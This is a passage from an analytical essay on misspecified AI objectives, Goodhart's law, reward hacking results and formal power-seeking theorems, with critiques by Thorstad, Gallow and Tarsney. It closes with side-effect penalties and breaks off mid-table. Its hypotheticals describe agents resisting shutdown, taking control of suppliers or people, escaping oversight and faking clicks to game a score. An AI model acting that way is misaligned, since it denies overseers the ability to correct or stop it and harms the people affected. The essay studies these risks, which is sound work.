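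The argument fails where there is no trade-off. Keeping old articles online costs almost nothing, so the program has little to gain by deleting them. If readers stay longer and click more ads when articles are accurate, keeping them accurate helps the program reach its goal.

The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* asks whether a modest target would also avoid the problem. It imagines an AI that can build 10 widgets by ordinary methods, 15 by efficient ones, or an astronomical number by taking over the world. An AI that wants as many as possible has a reason to choose the takeover, while one that aims for exactly 15 seems to have none. But production varies from day to day. If the AI's score is minus the squared distance from 15, its expected score is

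−(variance of output) − (average output − 15)².

Once the average is 15, the AI can only do better by making output steadier, so a modest target for output leads it to reduce variance as far as it can. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or, according to the post, remove people who could get in the way.

But this is a much weaker reason to take control than the maximiser has. If the variance is 4, perfect control would raise the AI's expected score by only 4 points. A 2 per cent chance that people respond by stopping production would lower it by 0.02 × 15², or 4.5 points, so the AI would do better not to take control.

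### Ten units of resources

Suppose a news site has ten units of resources to divide between clicks, accuracy and user welfare. Its true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on one thing adds less than the unit before. The site starts with 1 unit on clicks, 3 on accuracy, 3 on welfare and 3 idle. An optimiser that maximises only clicks then takes over, and it uses the idle units before it takes any from accuracy and welfare.

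| Clicks | Accuracy | Welfare | Idle | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5.46 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.28 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

Using the idle units raises the site's value to 5.46, just below the maximum of 5.48 that an equal division would give. A company that reviewed the optimiser then would probably be delighted. Even with 8 units on clicks, the site's value is still higher than at the start. Almost three-quarters of the fall from 5.46 to 3.16 comes from moving the last two units, because removing the last unit from accuracy subtracts a full point, while an extra unit on clicks by then adds less than 0.2.

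Early gains therefore don't show that an objective is safe. The optimiser may not yet have run out of harmless ways to improve its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of language-model training, describes a similar pattern, in which high scores go with real quality at first but the correlation later breaks down. The company would learn more by asking where the resources for the extra clicks came from than by counting the clicks.

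### When can the loss grow without limit?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's observation into a mathematical model. A "human" cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A "robot" is given a proxy, a measure that counts only some of those attributes. A resource constraint limits how much of everything there can be at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

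Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

In the ten-unit example the floor is zero and the site keeps a value of 3.16, which is poor but hardly a catastrophe. Under the main theorem, the outcome can be much worse if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Mathematically, the set of possible states above any given level of utility must be *compact*, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Given the first condition, for any level of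 utility, however low, a low enough floor guarantees that the robot will end up below that level.

Diminishing returns satisfy the first condition if the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows, each attribute contributes separately to both utility and resource use, and the resources needed to add more of an attribute never fall to zero.

A small change to the ten-unit example shows how much the result depends on the floor. Suppose *x* units of anything are worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ instead of the square root of *x*. The new formula also works for negative amounts. Negative welfare would mean readers are worse off than if they had never visited the site. Each unit the optimiser takes from them is another unit for clicks. The best possible value is 2.7 in every row.

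| Floor for accuracy and welfare | Units that end up on clicks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| −5 | 20 | −61 |
| −10 | 30 | −2,045 |

The objective and the optimiser are the same in each case. On a real website, readers can close the page, which limits how much the optimiser can harm them. An agent that gained power over its readers could weaken that limit.

The paper's own example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the possible loss is limited because the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the example meets the conditions of their theorem, and that optimising any pair of attributes eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

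Neither claim follows from the formulas given. The model assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but the square of −3 is 9, so pushing diversity below zero uses resources. The robot would stop at zero. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, each ends at about 7.07 and total utility is 14.14, compared with a best possible 20. If revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, utility begins at 16, can rise to 20 on the way and ends at 14.14, so people lose a little. But if all four attributes start at 3, utility rises from 12 to 14.14. The error is only in the illustration and doesn't affect the theorem.

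The theorem may be less surprising than it looks. In the published reviews from NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer's summary of the main theorem was that moving arbitrarily far must do arbitrary harm unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without doing so. The reviewer also thought the result depended heavily on the assumption of strictly increasing functions. For the resource constraint, this assumption means that every attribute competes with every other. The model therefore assumes the trade-off that Russell's argument depends on, and can't show how common such trade-offs are.

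Another reviewer objected that the model describes an AI able to perform any task, whereas engineers design and test real systems for particular ones. This is a good objection to applying the theorem to a program that ranks advertisements, but it is weaker for an agent that can write code and spend money.

The paper's other remedy, besides preventing side effects directly, is to keep changing the objective. In the original ten-unit example, clicks were a sensible objective at first because the site had so few that an extra unit of clicks was worth more than an extra unit of anything else. Once clicks had more than 3 units, the company should have switched to accuracy or welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated switches keep improving the outcome, as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react.

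The robot must also let people change its objective, and a click agent that plans far ahead has a reason not to let them. A third reviewer pointed out that people would need to know their true utility function to choose the right attributes, and if they knew it, they could give it to the robot directly.

Even a proxy that omits nothing can fail if its weights are wrong. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy gives a small reward for an instrumental goal and a large one for the final goal. Suppose a system earns 5 points for each round it keeps a customer browsing and 100 points for a sale, but can earn nothing for 1,000 rounds after a sale. Selling then brings in about 0.1 points a round, so the system earns far more by never selling anything.

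### Externalities and Goodhart's law

Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an *externality*. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, harms people downstream. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said that economists were making essentially his point, since externalities are what an objective leaves out and the system damages. He added that a government can measure pollution fairly easily and tax it, but that it is very hard to put a price on changing what people want or believe. LeCun was more hopeful, because laws have long corrected the objectives of companies and governments. He conceded that this sometimes fails with such powerful bodies, and considered those failures a more immediate threat to humanity's existence than AI.

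Unlike an externality, which by definition falls on outsiders, an omission can also hurt the people who set the objective, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. And a tax works only if it affects something the decision-maker wants. If an agent counts only clicks, a tax on the company gives the agent no reason to change unless the company takes the money out of the agent's budget.

*Goodhart's law* is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values.

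Suppose a company tests thousands of advertisements and keeps the one with the most clicks. Some clicks come from real interest, and others are accidental, caused by something like a badly placed button. If the numbers of interested and accidental clicks are independent, vary equally across advertisements and follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's lead over the average will come from real interest, so choosing it still helps. But if a few advertisements get enormous numbers of accidental clicks, the winner will almost certainly be one of them, and readers will probably be no more interested in it than in the average advertisement.

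*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that how the errors relate to the goal also matters. In one of its cases, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so maximising the measure drives the goal towards zero. This would happen if the accidental clicks came mainly from advertisements for things nobody wanted.

The ten-unit example fits Goodhart's law in that clicks stop being a good guide to the site's true value. But the click count is accurate, and clicks are worth something throughout. The harm comes from what the site gives up to get them. Goodhart's law can also apply when the site gives up nothing. For example, picking the wrong advertisement from a list takes no resources away from accuracy or welfare.

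### Do more capable optimisers do more damage?

If an optimiser harms what its objective leaves out, a better optimiser might do more harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty proxies, then scored them by the true objective. As the agents got larger, the true score fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

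One traffic task rewarded models for high average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Smaller models let a car join the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger models stopped the car before it could join. This raised the average speed, because most of the cars were already on the motorway, but it also raised the average journey time, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

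One proxy entirely left out the political cost of pandemic restrictions, and another left out the expense of treating a patient. The true score fell for both as models grew. It did not fall for three of the four proxies that only gave something the wrong weight. One of those three, in the Atari game, gave too little weight to smooth movement, and training an agent on it for longer did eventually lower the true score.

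Capability can help, as it did with another Atari proxy, which rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true score was the number of points in the game. Larger models shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start.

Results from language models are also mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used the same imperfect scoring model to train models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger model gained less from this training but did not over-optimise more. Both models' true scores peaked after training had moved them about the same distance from their original behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*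 (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, so greater capability gave some protection here.

How far a developer can safely optimise a model also depends on the quality of the measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied scoring models trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. They found that the true gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far optimisation moves the model from its original behaviour. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so the developer can usefully move the model twice as far, but the gain is only about 1.4 times as large. A stronger optimiser can therefore quickly pass the point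 where its measure is useful, and moving that point further out takes much more data.

A more capable system might also create resources instead of only moving them. If the optimiser in the original ten-unit example doubled the site's resources and spent all 20 units on clicks, the true value would be 4.47, slightly more than at the start, even with nothing left for accuracy or welfare. In the version with a floor of −10, any number of clicks is worth at most one point, so growth could not make up for the 2,046 points lost on accuracy and welfare.

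## Do the theorems show that most goals favour gaining power?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot already controls the world as far as its resources allow. Other researchers have tried to prove theorems about whether an agent would try to gain control in the first place, whatever its final goal. The best-known are by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to find out whether the worry about machines seeking power comes only from imagining them as people, as critics such as LeCun and Zador had suggested.

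The theorems use a Markov decision process, like the one with the coffee robot, but leave the rewards unspecified. The environment determines which states the agent can reach, and the theorems describe the best plans under different rewards. To represent a highly intelligent agent, they assume it follows an *optimal policy*, a rule that picks the best action in every state.

### Power as an average

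In this model, an agent has power if it could do well at many different goals. To measure the power of a state, Turner and colleagues take a range of *reward functions* (rules that give each state a reward). For each one they work out the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, and then they average the results. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

((1 − *g*) / *g*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

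where *g* is the discount factor, *V*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't change it. The factor in front turns a total over time into a reward per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as *g* approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or stay on and settle permanently into running a news site, a games site or a shop. Being off has a reward too, because the agent's goal may concern what the world is like after it switches off. Let each of the four rewards be a random number between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the agent's power is 3/4 while it can still choose among the three businesses, and 1/2 once it is off.

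These figures depend on which goals are averaged. If every goal rewarded only the off state, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that holds whatever range of goals you start with.

### What "most goals" means

Any four different rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three businesses and the off state in 24 ways, each of which is a different goal. A patient agent does best by switching off for the 6 goals that give the off state the highest reward, and by staying on for the other 18.

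Turner and colleagues define an option as better for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many rearrangements of them favour it as favour the alternative. The proof swaps rewards between states. If a goal makes the off state best, swapping the off state's reward with the news site's makes staying on best. Every goal that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and the goals that favour the games site or the shop are additional goals that favour staying on.

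They prove two main results with this method. The first is that *states with more options have more power* for most reward functions. One set of options counts as larger than another if it contains a copy of it, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. The second is that *keeping options open tends to be optimal*. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of the other, going to the larger part is best for most reward functions. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger part as the smaller. The figure of three in four is specific to this example.

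Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a version that needs less symmetry. It covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For any given state, most reward functions will not lead such an agent to stay there forever. The agent may still pass through that state, but it can't leave a permanent shutdown, so it tends to avoid one. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions favour keeping the player alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

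Whether most goals favour staying on depends on how much the agent values future rewards. Suppose an agent that stays on must wait one step before it can choose a business. With a discount factor of 0, it compares only the reward for waiting with the reward for being off, so half of all goals favour switching off. Like the click program that counts only the page now loading, it gains nothing from having options later.

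Keeping options open can also prevent harm. Breaking a vase is irreversible, so Turner and colleagues suggest that most goals favour leaving it intact, at least at first.

### When gaining power is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that the best plan doesn't always gain power, so the link between the two isn't true by definition. Suppose an agent can either go straight to a room that leads to two places where it could settle, or enter a hall, where it can settle or go on to the room. The hall gives it three places to end up and the room only two, so their powers are 3/4 and 2/3. But going through the hall wastes a step if the agent's favourite place lies beyond the room. The hall is the better choice only if the agent wants to stay there, which is true of 1 goal in 3. The published counterexample has the same figures, and Turner repeated it in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*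 (2022).

The result about keeping options open avoids this problem by comparing parts of the environment that the agent can't move between. Turner and colleagues think choices between such parts are fairly common where actions are irreversible. Permanent shutdown involves such a choice, but renting more servers usually doesn't, since an agent that declines can normally rent them later.

The definition of power also includes plans that an agent might never find. In one of the paper's examples, there is always some plan by which a reader picks the winning lottery ticket. In another, an agent could reach five end states, but two of them require it to pick one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With the random rewards used above, the agent has a power of 1/2 if it acts blindly, 3/4 once it has found the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows about all five. An agent can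 therefore gain power by learning, but counting every possible plan may greatly overstate what a real system could do.

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, but in many real tasks some information is hidden, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power means taking it from somebody else.

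### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but questions what we can conclude from the count. He replaces the off state with *Dreamland*, a network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Nothing that happens there affects anybody. The agent might count sheep, for example.

If Dreamland has four states, the agent can end up in seven places, and a state in Dreamland is best for 4 in every 7 goals. The table uses the same random rewards as before.

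| Alternative to staying in the world | Power of the alternative | Power of staying | Goals that favour the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (one state) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 in 4 |
| Dreamland with two states | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2 in 5 |
| Dreamland with four states | 4/5 | 3/4 | 4 in 7 |

In the last row, an agent counting sheep has more "power" than one that runs businesses. "Power" here means how much choice an agent has among states that its goal might reward, not how much influence it has over people.

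Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could easily make them safe. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. He has a lot of sympathy with the second reply, but if adding states to Dreamland makes no difference to what an agent does, it is hard to see why having only one off state should make a difference either.

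This is a good objection to predicting behaviour by counting states. A defender could count only the differences that could plausibly matter to a real goal, but that requires deciding which goals are plausible, and the theorem was supposed to work without that information. The objection is much weaker against Omohundro's original argument. A click agent would avoid being off because it can't win clicks in that state, and it would refuse to enter Dreamland for the same reason, however many states Dreamland contains.

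### Would anyone build an agent with a rearranged goal?

Thorstad argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do from rearranged versions of its goal, because the agent acts on the goal it has. He imagines being able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four outcomes, 18 make a crime the best option, the same proportion that favoured staying on. But it isn't just luck that he would help her, because he didn't get his values at random.

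In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls a related problem *designer neutrality*. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, so at most they show that designers should use some judgement.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that people may be more likely to choose some rearrangements than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. The faulty proxies described earlier suggest they may well be right, but this is a separate claim about how hard design is, and the count provides no evidence for it.

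Training can change how often switching off is best, depending on whether it covers shutdown. Suppose training has taught the agent to prefer the news site to the games site and the games site to the shop, but the agent has never faced a shutdown. Being off could still come first, second, third or last in its ranking. If these four positions are equally likely, switching off is best in 1 case out of 4, as before training. If the agent has also learned that being off is better than running the shop, the figure rises to 1 in 3. If training has taught it to prefer being off to everything else, switching off is always best.

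Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár built on Turner and colleagues' model to study trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Thorstad groups the paper with the theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which he distinguishes from theorems about pursuing power.

Thorstad makes this distinction to object to *premise shifting*, or proving one claim when the argument needs another. An agent might keep its options open in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Even if it would resist being switched off, it might want far less power than a catastrophe would require. Turner and colleagues themselves describe the resource claim as a conjecture, which supports his objection.

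He also complains that these models describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but foolish enough to think like simple reward learners. This is less convincing, because Turner and colleagues make no assumptions about how an agent thinks. They ask only which plan is best, and finding it may take any amount of understanding. Whether an agent with that much understanding would have a goal that ignores people is a question about its values, which the theorem doesn't address.

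### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an older model that doesn't involve counting goals. It divides the universe into regions. The agent's actions in each region may use up or produce resources, and its final score is the sum of its scores across regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term *cheap lunch* for a plan that returns at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. They prove that every optimal plan takes resources from a region if the agent doesn't care what happens there and a cheap lunch there would provide resources that let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. This still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

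Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how this works. Imagine a click region containing eight 0s and a readers' region containing eight 1s. The agent scores a point for every 1 in the click region. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it uses only the click region, it can score at most 4, by burning four 0s to change the other four. If it burns all the readers' bits instead, it can change all eight 0s and score 8.

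Suppose the agent also values each 1 in the readers' region at *w* points. It would lose 8*w* points and gain 4 by burning all eight, so it spares them only if *w* is at least 0.5. Even then, the readers are safe only because they happen to want the same thing as the agent. If they had set some of their bits to 0, the agent would change or burn nearly all of those 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that any optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in a region the agent values.

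They use the model to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone because space has plenty of resources. An agent that can take resources from both Earth and space has no reason to choose between them. Earth's resources include sunlight, which delivers about ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. They also argue that such an agent would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force.

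Both answers depend on how much the agent would lose by using force, and this is the model's weakest point. The model treats the agent as separate from its environment, which the two researchers say makes self-preservation awkward to study. The model can include other agents only if the agent can predict what they will do. Zador's objection to the coffee robot was that people would fight back, and the model can represent that only as a loss somebody has already calculated.

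### What if an agent's desires were random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow looks for convergent goals by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely random. Sia may care about how things happen as well as how they end. For instance, if she wants to calculate digits of pi, she might also dislike interrupting the calculation to turn people into raw materials.

When Sia's desires can vary this much, little follows about what she will choose. Gallow proves that if she faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. If she has *n* actions to choose from, she has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one.

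But Gallow does find that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. There is no similar bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

The first bias is easiest to see in the example with three businesses. Suppose that switching off leaves the future to people, who are equally likely to bring about any of a huge number of outcomes. Some would be good by the agent's standards and others bad, so the average reward would be close to 1/2. Switching off would then be best only if all three businesses had rewards below 1/2, which happens for 1 goal in 8 instead of 1 in 4. A chance of 1 in 8 is the lowest that Gallow's rule allows with four options. The bias could also favour shutdown, because a new and disruptive agent might make the future less predictable if it survived.

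None of these biases is a guarantee. An agent whose only goal is to press a button has a reason to press it even if doing so will change its goal. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a stockpile of resources, since gathering one would delay the delivery. More options also take longer to consider. Thorstad adds that, according to Gallow, taking power from humanity could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

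Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly. This is a persuasive reply to anyone who thinks the danger follows from rationality alone. It applies less to the systems people are likely to build, because nobody trains an AI to have random desires. Gallow calls it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task would probably want to do that task, but sets that concern aside for the sake of argument.

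### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney also uses random goals but defines power differently. In his model, an agent's power depends on which *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position allows every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can usually, by doing nothing, bring about the same outcome as if it had died.

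Sometimes the better position lets the agent improve on every lottery available in the other, whichever outcomes it prefers. Money or computing power might come close to this. When a position has this advantage, any agent that cares about the outcome at all will choose it, and will even accept some risk to reach it. Gallow had warned that a claim like this can become trivially true if power just means being able to achieve one's ends. Tarsney replies that his results are fairly elementary but still informative, because they imply that agents would make sacrifices to gain power.

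Real choices are rarely so clear, because taking one option usually rules out others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict what an agent with a random goal will probably do. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

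| Agent's goal | Expected score in position A | Expected score in position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes score 1, one scores 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome scores 1, three score 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which position is more attractive depends on the agent's goal.

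This problem disappears if the agent can get *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. He therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of getting that much power, unless they expect to do very well without it or trying to get it would greatly set back their goals. He thinks it may be of little use in a world full of strong rivals, much like today's.

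Whether the thesis predicts anything therefore depends heavily on the agent's situation. This is consistent with the disagreement between Russell and Zador, who imagined the coffee robot in very different situations. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. But he points out that the precise odds may not matter much, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

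Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses anything. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. A click agent and the company that wants to switch it off would be in that position.

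### What this means for clicks

If we know that an agent's goal is to win clicks, a theorem about most goals doesn't show whether that goal favours gaining power. Turner and colleagues say that their results also apply when the reward function is known. That is true, but the theorem still describes rearrangements of that function, which assign the same rewards to different states, while the agent will act on the original function.

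Suppose that an agent can win a million clicks next year by running the news site, 700,000 with the games site or 400,000 with the shop. If the company plans to switch it off and stop advertising, being off is worth no clicks and the agent has a reason to resist. If the company plans to replace it with a better system that will win 1.2 million clicks, the agent has a reason to let itself be switched off. In both cases, 18 of the 24 ways of rearranging the four rewards favour staying on, so we can't tell from this count whether an agent would resist a shutdown or welcome it.

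To tell them apart, the company has to ask how each action, including acquiring money or servers, would affect the number of clicks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is more helpful than a count of goals because it starts with what the agent values and compares what the agent gains by taking resources with what it loses by taking them.

Counting goals might still be useful if nobody knows the agent's final goal, since training a system to win clicks doesn't guarantee that it will value them for their own sake. It might instead want to get a high number in the log, win the engineers' approval or just finish today's task. But these goals are not equally likely, so the company would need evidence about which ones its training tends to produce. It would then have to check how a shutdown would affect each one.

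## Would limits, safeguards or a better grasp of instructions remove the danger?

If a company finds that its click agent has a reason to resist shutdown, the company could try to remove that reason by setting a smaller task, penalising harm, making the agent search less hard for the best plan, or leaving it unsure of what the company wants. None of these measures may be necessary if the agent understands its instructions well enough.

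### Tasks that end

LeCun first responded to the coffee robot example by saying that the robot's reason to protect itself ends when the coffee arrives. An advertising agent could similarly have a fixed target, such as 1,000 clicks. After the thousandth click, more money or servers would add nothing to its score.

Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and still go on gathering resources, because it can never be quite certain that it has made 32 that meet the specification. It could count them again, then test them, then test the testing equipment. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue if checking uses up nothing it cares about and it has nothing better to do.

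Suppose the click agent scores 1 if it meets its target and 0 if it does not. The log shows 1,000 clicks, but some may have come from bots, so the agent is only 99 per cent sure that it has met the target. Suppose also that each check, with any repairs that follow, halves the remaining doubt.

| Checks made | Chance that the target is met | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – |
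| 1 | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 99.75% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 99.875% | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 99.9375% | 0.000625 |

The agent never stops checking if checks carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 0.001 points per check it stops after three, because the fourth would lose more points than it gains.

Like the AI that aimed for exactly 15 widgets, the agent has little to gain by taking control. No plan can add more than 0.01 to its score, so it should reject any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of ruining the result. Escaping the company's control would probably be riskier than that.

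A penalty on effort has to cover the right things, though. If it covers only the agent's own computing time, the penalty is smaller for writing a script to fake 50 clicks than for finding 50 readers. The agent might also use one command to start a second program that does the checking, and the penalty wouldn't count that program's effort.

The company will want another 1,000 clicks tomorrow. If the agent cares only about the current request, each task does end, and LeCun is right. If it has instead acquired the goal of meeting every request it will ever receive, it is in the same position as the robot with 100 cups of coffee to deliver. Both agents would behave the same way on an ordinary day, so the company might not know which one it had.

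### Adding safeguards and correcting them later

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, and compared this to building a car without brakes. AI researcher Francesca Rossi said designers would give the robot guidelines and priorities so that it understood that coffee is not worth a human life.

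A safeguard term works in Russell's example. If the robot loses 10 points for injuring anybody, it will never do so to improve its chance of earning 1 point for coffee. But it is difficult to cover cases nobody has thought of. Russell replied that there was no hope of working out the right objective in advance and building it into the machine. Richard Mallah, who also took part, said there were too many caveats to add one by one, and that people had strong financial reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

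LeCun accepted much of this, agreeing that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He concluded that people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He also wanted an easy way to teach machines the finer points of an objective through interaction, much as people educate children. He expected machines to be easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws can only reward or punish behavior.

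He thought the remaining disagreement might be about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Instrumental convergence is an argument about that risk, because it implies that an agent has a reason to protect its goal from updates. Correcting faults as they appear is a sound policy for a ranking system, but it is much less reliable for an agent that can interfere with its engineers. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the debate, added that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a faulty objective and do more damage when they succeed, which leaves people less time to react.

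LeCun also argued that people could attack the hardware a dangerous machine depends on, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He later compared these defending machines to police with authority over AI systems but not over people. He gave no evidence that the defenders would always win, and they would first have to find the rogue agent, which could have copied itself to many places.

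Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take such a risk with humanity's existence. Safeguards that work 999 times out of 1,000 are excellent for a coffee robot, but they may not be good enough if the one failure is permanent and many companies are building such systems.

### Penalising side effects in general

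Even if nobody can list every harm, a single penalty might cover all large changes to the world. Most proposals subtract it from the agent's reward. The penalty measures how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and a weight sets how much the penalty counts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the change by what the agent can no longer bring about. For every possible state of the world, they compare how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline and from where things now stand. They count only the losses, then take the average over all states. In symbols, the penalty is

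the average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0),

where *R* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when *s* is easier to reach. If the world has ten states and pushing a box into a corner puts four of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. Pushing it somewhere from which only one state is out of reach costs 0.1. A cruder rule that asked only whether the agent could undo what it had done would give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

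*Attainable utility preservation* uses goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the agent its real task and a set of extra goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal if it acted and if it did nothing. It adds up the sizes of the differences, counting gains and losses alike, and divides by the total it could achieve by doing nothing.

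Suppose the click agent could score 10, 20 and 30 on three extra goals if it did nothing, and 12, 25 and 38 if it rented ten servers. The differences add up to 15, which is 0.25 of the 60 it could score by doing nothing. Multiplying 0.25 by the paper's usual weight of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.17, so the agent should rent the servers only if the extra clicks are worth more than that. This penalty directly addresses instrumental convergence, because if resources are useful for most goals, gathering them changes the agent's scores on most of the extra goals and raises the penalty.

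### What the penalties achieved in tests

Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five tiny grid worlds. A good agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, avoid bumping into a person, leave an off switch alone, leave a rescued vase where it was safe, and leave alone a pallet that had nothing to do with its task.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
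| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
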